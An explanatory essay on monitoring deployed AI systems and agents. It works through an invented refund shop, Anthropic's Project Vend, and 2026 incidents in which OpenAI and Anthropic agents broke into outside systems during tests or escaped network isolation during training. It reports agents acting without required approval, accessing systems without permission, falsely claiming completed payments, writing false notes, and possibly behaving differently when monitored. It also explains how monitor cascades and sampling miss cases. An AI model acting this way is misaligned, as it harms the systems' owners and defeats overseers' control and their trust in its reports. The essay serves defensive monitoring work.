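The reward keeps rising, but the replies get worse after 2,000 steps. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about seven percentage points, so the drop from 66% to 51% is unlikely to be due to chance. The shop should keep the model from step 2,000 and find out why later replies scored so well. Staff should judge whether each reply follows the policy. If they judge only how pleasant it is, they may make the same mistake as the customers.

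Somebody should also read a random sample of the replies and the ones with the highest rewards. Reading the highest-scoring replies is often the quickest way to find out what the reward encourages. If 20 of the top 30 grant refunds the shop did not owe, staff can see the problem even if they didn't know which metric to track.

Finally, a tester's doubt should be enough to stop a release. Vague doubts will often be wrong, so the shop could make the stop temporary, lasting until two people who did not build the new version have read 100 of its conversations and looked for whatever troubled the tester. That takes about a day. If a delay costs $500 and a bad release costs $6,000, the stop is worthwhile when the tester has more than about an 8% chance of being right, provided the reading would reveal the fault.

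### Whether one can find only what one looks for

One objection to these checks is that engineers can track only behaviours they have already thought of. OpenAI had thought of sycophancy before it released GPT-4o, so that release is a weak example of the problem. Its published guidelines for the model's behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had not made such a test part of its release process.

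The goblins are a better example, since hardly anyone would have listed them as a risk. But engineers can search for changes without deciding in advance what to look for, by counting every word in the replies of an old and a new version and listing those whose frequency has changed most.

Suppose "goblin" appears in 40 of 100,000 replies from the old version and 110 of 100,000 from the new one, a rise of 175%. If the engineers check 50,000 different words, they have to divide the usual 5% limit by 50,000, as in the drift tests, which gives a limit of one in a million. The rise in "goblin" passes this limit, but a rise of 52%, from 40 to 61, would not, and the engineers would need between five and six times as many replies to detect it. A new model will change the frequency of many words for harmless reasons, so somebody still has to read the list of words that pass.

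Word counts are less useful for detecting a habit such as agreeing too readily, because a model can express it in many ways. Engineers can instead compare both versions' answers to the same real conversations, as in shadow running. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took recent conversations, removed details that identified users, had the new model write its own last reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI warned that users' requests change over time and that it could not always reconstruct the original conditions faithfully. Automatic labels cover only behaviours that somebody has defined, but people who read the two replies side by side can notice others.

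The objection is right about some habits. If the shop's assistant starts treating every customer's story about a sick child as true, its wording may hardly change and the customers will not complain. Someone reading 100 replies may see only one such case, and it will look like kindness. Comparing versions also cannot reveal a habit that both share. The March version of GPT-4o was already too flattering, so comparing it with the April version would have measured only the increase. The shop can reduce the second problem by keeping several hundred replies written by its own staff and comparing each new version's replies with those too.

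## Monitoring agents that act over many steps

Reading every reply does not show what the assistant did before writing it. This matters once the invented shop turns its refund assistant into an agent that chooses its own steps and pays refunds itself. An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its steps on one task. The shop's traces contain the trajectory if they include every tool call and its result.

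### Four refunds with the same final message

Naveed and colleagues list several faults that a final response can hide, such as loops, needless tool calls and partly completed tasks. Suppose a shop owes four customers $300 each, and its rules require staff approval for refunds above $250. All four receive the message "We have refunded $300 to your card."

| What the agent did | Fault | Check that would find it |
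|---|---|---|
| Found the order, read the policy, got approval and paid | None | – |
| Searched for the same policy passage 40 times, then got approval and paid | Needless steps | Count repeated tool calls |
| Got approval, but the payment tool returned an error and no money moved | False claim of completion | Compare the message with the payment record |
| Paid without asking staff | Right answer, forbidden action | Look for an approval before each refund above $250 |

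A judge that reads only the messages would give all four the same mark. Comparing the payments with what the shop owed would reveal the failed payment, but not the 40 searches or the missing approval. The missing approval did no harm this time because the refund was correct. But staff review large refunds to stop incorrect ones, and they cannot do that if the agent pays without asking.

The checks in the table only compare records, so an ordinary program can run them on every claim. The shop still needs a judge or a human reader for faults that are hard to write as rules, such as a misleading explanation of the policy.

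The shop also has to check steps together. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. Three payments of $100 are each below the shop's limit, so the limit has to apply to the total for each claim. After incidents with a model that worked on tasks for long periods, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt its safeguards, partly around monitoring whole trajectories.

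Judging each step separately also produces more false alarms as tasks get longer. If a check wrongly flags one harmless step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will flag 2% of harmless trajectories with 20 steps but 63% of those with 1,000 steps.

### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how an agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic worked with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad where customers paid.

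The agent was told to make a profit and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices, searched the web for suppliers and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could also email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler. The shop's history was too long for the model's context window, so the agent had tools for keeping notes on, for example, its balance and expected cash flow.

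The shop lost money. Its value dropped most steeply after one employee asked for a tungsten cube and others began ordering metal cubes too. The agent quoted prices without researching them and sold many cubes for less than it had paid.

Some mistakes were obvious from a single exchange. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

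Other mistakes became visible only over days or weeks. Customers talked the agent into handing out many discount codes. A 25% discount can easily remove all the profit. If a shop buys a drink for $2 and normally sells it for $2.50, it loses about 12 cents on every can sold at 25% off. One employee asked the agent why it gave Anthropic staff that discount when they made up 99% of its customers. The agent called this an excellent point and later announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. A judge reading only the announcement would have rated it well, because it was sensible. Somebody had to compare it with the sales that followed to find the fault.

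The strangest episode began on 31 March, when the agent referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, although nobody by that name worked there. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees pointed out that a language model cannot do this, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then recorded a meeting with them in its notes, although no such meeting took place, and afterwards returned to normal. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered.

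This episode shows that an agent's notes can be false, and an agent that relies on them may act on the errors for weeks. The hypothetical shop should therefore check its assistant against records the assistant cannot write, such as bank statements. One episode in one month cannot show how often such episodes occur.

### The shop's second phase

Anthropic and Andon Labs continued the experiment in a second phase with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and also opened shops in New York and London. According to Anthropic's report on this phase, *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on.

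One of the most effective changes, according to Anthropic, was requiring the agent to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Its prices went up and its delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. The agent could also see what it had paid for each item, look up its past dealings with customers, and collect money before it placed an order.

Anthropic did not test these changes one at a time. It also changed the model and the prompts, and its employees were getting tired of pressing the agent for deals. The results therefore do not show how much each change contributed.

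Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager, which set sales targets and decided on requests to treat customers leniently. The number of discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the manager approved these requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite the manager.

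Monitoring only the discounts would be misleading. Suppose a shop gives 50 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $10 each month, at a total cost of $200. If it then gives 10 discounts and 30 refunds of the same amounts, the total rises to $320. Someone monitoring only the discounts would see an 80% improvement, even though the shop is giving away 60% more money.

The manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Both were ready to sign a contract that fixed the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages for hours, drifting into talk of "eternal transcendence". A count of messages per hour would have revealed these exchanges, which customers would not have noticed.

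A program could also have checked the manager's arithmetic. In one message, the manager reported revenue of $2,649.20, a target of $15,000 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25, but the correct gap was $12,350.80.

Many customers deliberately tried to mislead the agents, so an ordinary shop might see fewer failures of this kind. People also still limited the damage, because the shopkeeper could not pay suppliers and had to check with a human before every purchase.

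### How long companies took to notice unauthorised actions in 2026

The shop's agents worked among colleagues who watched them. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems without permission, and in several cases the companies took days or months to notice. All the incidents in the table happened during tests or training, not in public use.

| Incident | What the company was doing | Date of the action | When the company noticed | Time taken |
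|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI was testing hacking ability | 11–13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI was testing general ability | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days |
| Three organisations | Anthropic was testing models before release | From April | By 30 July, when it disclosed the incidents | At most about four months |
| Access to the internet from an isolated system | OpenAI was training a model | 20 September | The same day | Less than 15 minutes |

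Only the companies could say when they made these discoveries, so the times in the last column depend on their own accounts. Outsiders can confirm some of the surrounding dates.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, stopped the July attack itself. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, on 16 July it disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* summarises the dates that OpenAI later gave in a talk. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on 16 July, unaware that its own agents had carried it out. On 19 July it began investigating a breach of its own systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials it had found, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that both companies were investigating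 the same incident.

Outside reports broadly agree with this timeline. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI confirmed its role roughly ten days after the intrusion. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over.

OpenAI had warnings before the attack. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May an internal team had seen agents reach the internet from a test that was supposed to be isolated. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool raised an alert about the agents' activity. Sabin reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could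 have responded earlier and that its training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour by mistake.

The nine days therefore do not measure how well OpenAI's monitors recognise misbehaviour. At least one alert had worked, but people had misjudged it. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company's misbehaviour monitors were not running in the tests where the incident began.

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent gained access to non-public files through a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records.

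TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on government documents, dates the breach to 19 June in Australian time and says OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing past activity. The one-day differences probably come from time zones.

OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. It emailed the agency on 10 September, using a public address for reporting security weaknesses. Services Australia informed the country's cyber security agency five days later, on 15 September, 89 days after the breach. An instant alarm could have saved only the first 54 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems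 had missed the breach.

Less is known about the timing at Anthropic. Sabin reports that both Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during tests before release. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that the tests at Anthropic go back to April. Anthropic could have noticed its incidents well before 30 July, since a company may investigate an incident and warn the victims before it publishes anything.

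OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face attack. According to Business Today, the new system flagged the breach in the September training run within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while training was still under way. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives the date as 20 September.

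The drop in detection time from days or weeks to minutes suggests that the expanded system works better, as does OpenAI's replay of the July incident through its new monitors. But one quick detection is weak evidence, because a company can report detection times only for incidents it has found. If agents had entered ten systems in September and the monitors had caught only one intrusion, OpenAI could still have reported a detection time of 15 minutes. OpenAI could not have included the Medicare breach in any average detection time until August.

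The invented shop should therefore run each new check on its old traces as well as on new claims. But it planned to delete most customers' messages after 30 days, so it could not reread them after 54 days. It should keep the list of tool calls, amounts and accounts opened for two years, as it does version stamps.

### False alarms when serious cases are very rare

People cannot read every trajectory that a large company's agents produce. AI News reports that OpenAI has used a model to review tens of millions of its internal agents' trajectories. Suppose a firm has 10 million trajectories, and in 100 of them an agent did something seriously wrong. Suppose also that an automatic check would flag 95% of those 100 and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless trajectories.

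The check finds 95 of the 100 serious cases. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 harmless trajectories, or about 10,000, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct.

The firm can send the flagged trajectories to a second check. Suppose this check also flags 95% of serious cases and 1% of harmless ones, and that its errors are independent of the first check's.

| Trajectories that remain | Serious | Harmless | Share that are serious |
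|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first check | 95 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | About 90 | About 100 | 47% |

If a person needs half an hour to read each trajectory, reading all those flagged by the first check would take about 5,000 hours, while reading only those still flagged after the second would take 95. To get the same precision from a single check, the firm would have to cut that check's false-flag rate from 0.1% to about 0.001%.

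The arithmetic is simpler with odds, the number of serious cases for each harmless one. Each check multiplies the odds by its sensitivity divided by its false-flag rate:

new odds = old odds × sensitivity / false-flag rate

The odds start at about 1 to 100,000. The first check multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.001, or 950, which gives about 1 to 105. The second multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.01, or 95, which gives about 0.9 to 1.

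The second check also raises the number of serious cases the firm misses from 5 to about 10. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that monitors miss misbehaviour in practice.

### When two checks make the same mistakes

The second check would help much less if it made the same mistakes as the first, for example if both often mistook routine maintenance for sabotage. If the second check cleared only 70% of the harmless trajectories it received, instead of 99%, 3,000 false alarms would remain and only about 3% of the flags would be correct.

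If the second check shares the first one's errors, it will probably flag nearly all the serious cases that the first one flagged. The small advantage is that the firm misses closer to 5 serious cases than 10, but staff have to read over 3,000 trajectories to find the other 95.

The manager in Anthropic's real shop was a poor second check because it ran on the same model as the agent it supervised and approved most of that agent's requests. A second check is more likely to make different mistakes from the first if it uses different evidence. In the invented shop, a language model could read the assistant's trajectory, and a separate program could compare the assistant's payments with the bank's records.

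OpenAI uses a series of checks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which draws on a company post of 29 October. Small classifiers first look for suspicious patterns in the numbers a model computes internally. OpenAI sets them to flag readily, which causes more false alarms. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines a longer part of the record. For sensitive work, a further stage compares the agent's record with outside evidence such as network logs before anyone gets an alert.

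OpenAI skips the small classifiers and has the language model check every turn in its most advanced training runs and in its staff's use of the coding tool Codex. This takes more computing time, but the classifiers can't filter out a case before the language model checks it.

### Sampling what the first check passed

OpenAI also sends the language model a random 5% of the activity that the small classifiers did not flag. In the invented firm with 10 million trajectories, this sample would contain about 500,000. The first check missed 5 serious cases, and the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the check had missed 60, the chance would be 95%. Random sampling can therefore show that a check misses most serious cases, but it usually won't find the few that a good check misses.

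The sample also adds work, because a second check with a false-flag rate of 1% would flag about 5,000 of these 500,000 harmless trajectories, in addition to the 100 it wrongly flagged before. The firm therefore needs a third check before it involves people. If that check also has a false-flag rate of 1% and its errors are independent, about 51 of the 5,100 false alarms would remain.

### Choosing a response to an uncertain alert

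How many false alarms a firm can accept depends on how it responds to each one. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's most urgent alerts typically reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes, and that some critical alerts automatically pause the work in question. Pausing often causes little disruption, so a firm can do it on much weaker evidence than it would need to wake someone at night.

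The invented shop could delay any payment that its check flags. Suppose one claim in 1,000 leads to a wrong $300 payment, and the check catches 95% of these but also flags 2% of the harmless claims. On a typical day it would delay about 21 payments, 20 of them correct. Staff can review all 21 in under two hours, at five minutes each. The 20 honest customers wait a little longer for their money, and the shop saves an average of $285 a day.

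The shop would have to organise this review itself, even if it rented its agent from a large AI company. OpenAI has adapted its monitoring for some customers' use of its most capable models, but it does not routinely send flagged cases from outside the company to its own human reviewers. Where automatic intervention is possible, its system can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The 18 minutes between the September breach and the start of human review are therefore a poor guide to how quickly a customer would catch a similar problem. If nobody at the shop reads the alerts over a weekend, a payment that the check flags on Friday evening could wait until Monday for review.

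## Judging whether the monitoring works

A dashboard with no alerts can mean that the system is healthy or that the monitoring misses faults. Suppose the invented shop's refund assistant has a serious fault in 100 out of 1,000 weeks, and the shop's checks never raise a false alarm. If the checks catch 90% of faults, 910 weeks pass without an alert, and 10 of those (1.1%) have a fault. If they catch half, 950 weeks pass without an alert, and 50 of those (5.3%) have a fault. If somebody has disconnected the checks, all 1,000 weeks pass without an alert and 10% have a fault, so the lack of alerts provides no information about whether the system is healthy.

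Anyone who relies on the dashboard needs to know what share of faults the monitoring catches. The shop cannot calculate this directly, because it has no complete list of its faults. It can estimate the share by planting faults, replaying old incidents, or comparing the faults monitoring finds with those customers report.

### Planting known faults

If engineers cause a fault on purpose, they know when it began and which part is faulty. The shop could do this on a copy of the refund assistant with payments switched off. Engineers might give it a day's prices in cents, fill in missing delivery dates with order dates, or give the search step last year's policy. They could also make the payment tool fail while the assistant tells the customer that the money is on its way.

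Naveed and colleagues recommend planting faults in the data, models, search steps, servers and tools, as well as failures that involve several of these at once. A firm that plants only one fault at a time won't learn whether its engineers could diagnose a case like Anthropic's routing fault, which a later change made much worse.

Suppose the shop plants 20 faults and its checks detect 16. The estimated sensitivity is 80%, but with so few faults the plausible range is about 58% to 92%. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because monitoring that misses 14% of such faults has about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

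The result also depends on the size of the faults. The check on the median price, for example, misses a switch to cents that affects few orders. Engineers should plant the same fault at several sizes, such as in all orders, 3% and 0.3%, to find the smallest one that the monitoring reliably catches.

The test should continue after the alarm goes off, because people can misjudge an alert, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face attack. The shop should let a planted fault run until somebody repairs it, and record how long each step took and whether the engineers traced the fault to the right part. The staff on duty should not know about the test, or they will watch the dashboard more closely than usual. One person who knows about the test must be able to stop it.

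Engineers can plant only the faults they can imagine, and they have probably written checks for the same ones. Estimates of the share of faults that the monitoring catches therefore tend to be too high. A team can reduce this bias by letting people who did not build the monitoring choose the faults.

### Replaying past incidents

Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitors against past incidents or planted faults before putting them into use. Past incidents include faults that nobody imagined beforehand. To replay an incident, engineers run its stored data through the current checks and see whether an alarm goes off.

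Suppose the shop has records of 12 incidents and its checks raise an alarm in 10 of them, or 83%. But engineers wrote those checks after studying eight of the incidents, and the checks catch all eight but only two of the other four. The fairer estimate is 50%, which is very rough because it is based on four incidents. The shop could get a better estimate by building its checks from older incidents and testing them on newer ones. OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face attack through its new monitors has the same weakness as the shop's 83%, because the company expanded its monitoring in response to that attack.

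Engineers should replay ordinary days too. If the checks catch all 12 incidents but also go off on 20 of 60 ordinary days, staff will soon ignore the alarms. The timing of each alarm also matters, since an alarm three days after the first complaints would count as a detection but would not have helped anyone.

The shop can replay an incident only if it still has the data, so it should save a redacted copy of each incident's traces separately before it deletes the customers' messages. A replay also cannot show what customers would have written if the monitoring had paused the conversation.

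The most serious limit is that the list contains only incidents somebody noticed. If nobody has ever noticed a certain kind of fault, the checks can score 100% in the replay and still miss every fault of that kind.

### Comparing monitoring with users' reports

Two separate lists of faults can give a rough estimate of how many are on neither. Suppose that in one year the shop's monitoring finds 40 faults and users report 25, with 20 faults on both lists. Monitoring has found 20 of the 25 faults that users reported, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all faults, its 40 are 80% of the total, and the total is 50:

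estimated total = found by monitoring × reported by users / found by both = 40 × 25 / 20 = 50

The two lists together contain 40 + 25 − 20 = 45 different faults. The estimated total is 40 × 25 / 20 = 50, so about five faults are on neither list. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a later catch has marks.

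Chance variation in the overlap gives a range of about 45 to 57 faults. That range assumes that the two sources find faults independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, some faults are more obvious than others, and both sources tend to find those. The table shows a year in which 30 of the shop's 90 faults are easy to find.

| | Faults | Found by monitoring | Reported by users | Found by both |
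|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy faults | 30 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Hard faults | 60 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| All faults | 90 | 40 | 25 | 20 |

The shop sees only the last three figures in the bottom row, so it still estimates 50 faults in total, including five missed by both sources. The actual number missed by both is 45. Most of the faults that users reported were easy to find, so monitoring found 80% of them, but it found only 44% of all faults.

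If the shop can sort its faults by how hard they are to find, it can estimate the number in each group separately. This gives 30 easy faults and 10 × 6 / 1 = 60 hard ones, which is correct. But the estimate for the hard faults depends on a single match. With two matches it would have been 30, and with none the formula would divide by zero.

The estimate is also too low if one source influences the other, for example if engineers search for faults wherever customers complain. It is too high if staff fail to recognise matches. For example, they may have to work out that a customer's complaint about a wrong date and an alarm about the order feed have the same cause. If staff recognised only 10 of the 20 matches, the formula would give 100 faults.

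Customers who wrongly receive money rarely complain, so the shop should also compare its monitoring with a random audit. Auditors choose claims regardless of how obvious a fault is, though they will mostly find faults that affect many claims. If monitoring had already found only half of the faults that an audit turned up, the shop should doubt the 80% figure. Users also reported five faults that monitoring missed. Engineers can look at what these five have in common and add a check for it.

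### What published evaluations measure

A firm that buys a monitoring tool would like to see such tests from the seller, but few sellers publish any. None of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues covers a whole system, and 78 of them present an approach or a tool. The review sorts these 78 by the evidence they provide and by whether they are academic publications or "gray literature", mainly product websites and preprints.

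| Evidence that monitoring works | Academic | Gray literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Offline or controlled test | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Total | 24 | 54 | 78 |

Most academic sources include some kind of test, while about four in five gray literature sources include none. The lack of testing is most serious for generative AI, because 46 of the 50 sources that cover it are gray literature. Sellers often report usage figures instead of test results. Coralogix claims more than 4,000 teams as users, and Superwise says it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs. Neither figure helps a buyer estimate what share of faults the product would catch.

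The nine live evaluations include LinkedIn's AlerTiger, which monitors the health of models, Data Sentinel, which checks incoming data, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block attempts to get round a model's safety limits. But a live evaluation doesn't necessarily test detection. Naveed and colleagues distinguish direct measures, such as the share of faults detected, from indirect ones, such as better business results after the monitoring triggers a response. If the invented shop installed new checks in November and sold more in December, Christmas would be a more likely explanation than the checks. Across all the evaluations, the review found much more evidence about technical detection and speed than about effects on staff or business results.

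The counts may not represent monitoring tools in general. Naveed and colleagues left out methods that had only benchmark results and no sign of practical use, so many offline studies are missing. They also left out products whose terms restrict research or comparison with competitors. A seller may have tested its product without publishing the results, in which case a buyer has to ask for them.

### What practitioners told NIST

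*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes monitoring difficult, based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), held the workshops in April and May 2025. The paper gives a total of more than 250 participants, though the attendance it lists for the three workshops adds up to 216. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements and excerpts from the papers into six categories of monitoring. The refund examples in the table are invented.

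| Category | What the shop could measure | A difficulty that NIST reports |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | The share of claims that the assistant settles correctly | Right answers are often late, costly or unavailable |
| Operational | Speed and failures of the servers | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand why it refused a claim | Unhappy users are the likeliest to answer surveys |
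| Security | Attempts to trick the assistant into paying | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether refusals respect consumer law | Rules change and differ between countries |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether it refuses some groups more often than others | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show in any one case |

Scattered logs make all three of the shop's tests harder. To replay an incident, engineers need the records of every part that handled the claim, and to compare two lists of faults, they have to trace each complaint to its cause. If the order feed, the language model and the payment tool keep separate logs without a common claim number, somebody has to match the records by hand.

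Firms also share few of their incidents with each other. A small firm may have had only three serious incidents and would benefit from replaying other firms' incidents. But Rao and colleagues found no agreed place to report them, and each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria. Participants complained that these databases depend heavily on news coverage, so they will usually omit a silent failure that never reached the press. Privacy law and promises to customers can also stop a firm from sharing its logs.

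Incentives make this worse. A firm that publishes an incident bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while other firms get most of the benefit. Participants also mentioned pressure to release quickly and customers who will not pay extra for monitoring. A manager whose bonus depends on having few incidents has a reason not to test the monitoring with planted faults, because each missed fault is unwelcome. The shop should therefore let somebody outside the manager's team run the tests.

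The security difficulty in the table especially affects tests of agents. If the shop uses an obviously fake claim to tempt its assistant into an unauthorised payment, the assistant may recognise the test and behave well, leaving the monitoring with nothing to detect. Engineers can instead write a false trajectory that contains such a payment and pass it directly to the monitoring, which tests the checks without relying on the agent to misbehave.

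NIST's findings report what experts said and do not measure how common each problem is. The organisers did not record the workshops, but worked from notes and participants' written comments. Still, many of the problems participants raised, including the lack of accepted standards for monitoring, also appear in papers.

### What EU law will require

In the European Union, some firms will have a legal duty to monitor their systems after release. The AI Act treats certain uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the firm that developed it, must set up and document a monitoring system that is proportionate to the technology and its risks. According to the text in RGPD's *Article 72*, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime. The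 data may come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, and must allow the provider to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements.

The 2024 version, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, also requires the system's technical documentation to include a written monitoring plan. The purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. Firms that already have such a plan under certain EU product laws may build on it instead of writing a separate one, as activemind.legal's *Article 72* shows.

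Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since changed parts of the article, according to an annotated copy of *Article 72*. The main duty remains, and the European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still summarises it as a requirement to collect and analyse data actively.

The 2026 amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Article 72 concerns only high-risk systems, so in practice providers will need their monitoring in place by the same dates.

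The duties described here set no minimum share of faults that the monitoring must catch, so a provider could document its monitoring thoroughly and still miss most faults.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should ask for records of tests, because a demonstration of the dashboard shows only that it can display data.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| How small a fault does the monitoring catch? | Results for planted faults by type and size, including the ones it missed |
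| Would it have caught recent incidents in time? | A replay of incidents that engineers did not use to build the checks, with the time of each alarm and the false alarms on ordinary days |
| What do users find that the monitoring misses? | Both lists of faults, matched by cause |
| Are the cases that raise no alarm really good? | Recent labels for a random sample of them |
| Does anyone act on an alarm on a Friday evening? | The log of an unannounced test, from the alarm to the repair |
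| Do the checks still fit the system? | The date of each check's last test beside the date of the last change to the model, prompt or data |
| Which parts have no check at all? | A map of the system with the checks marked on it |
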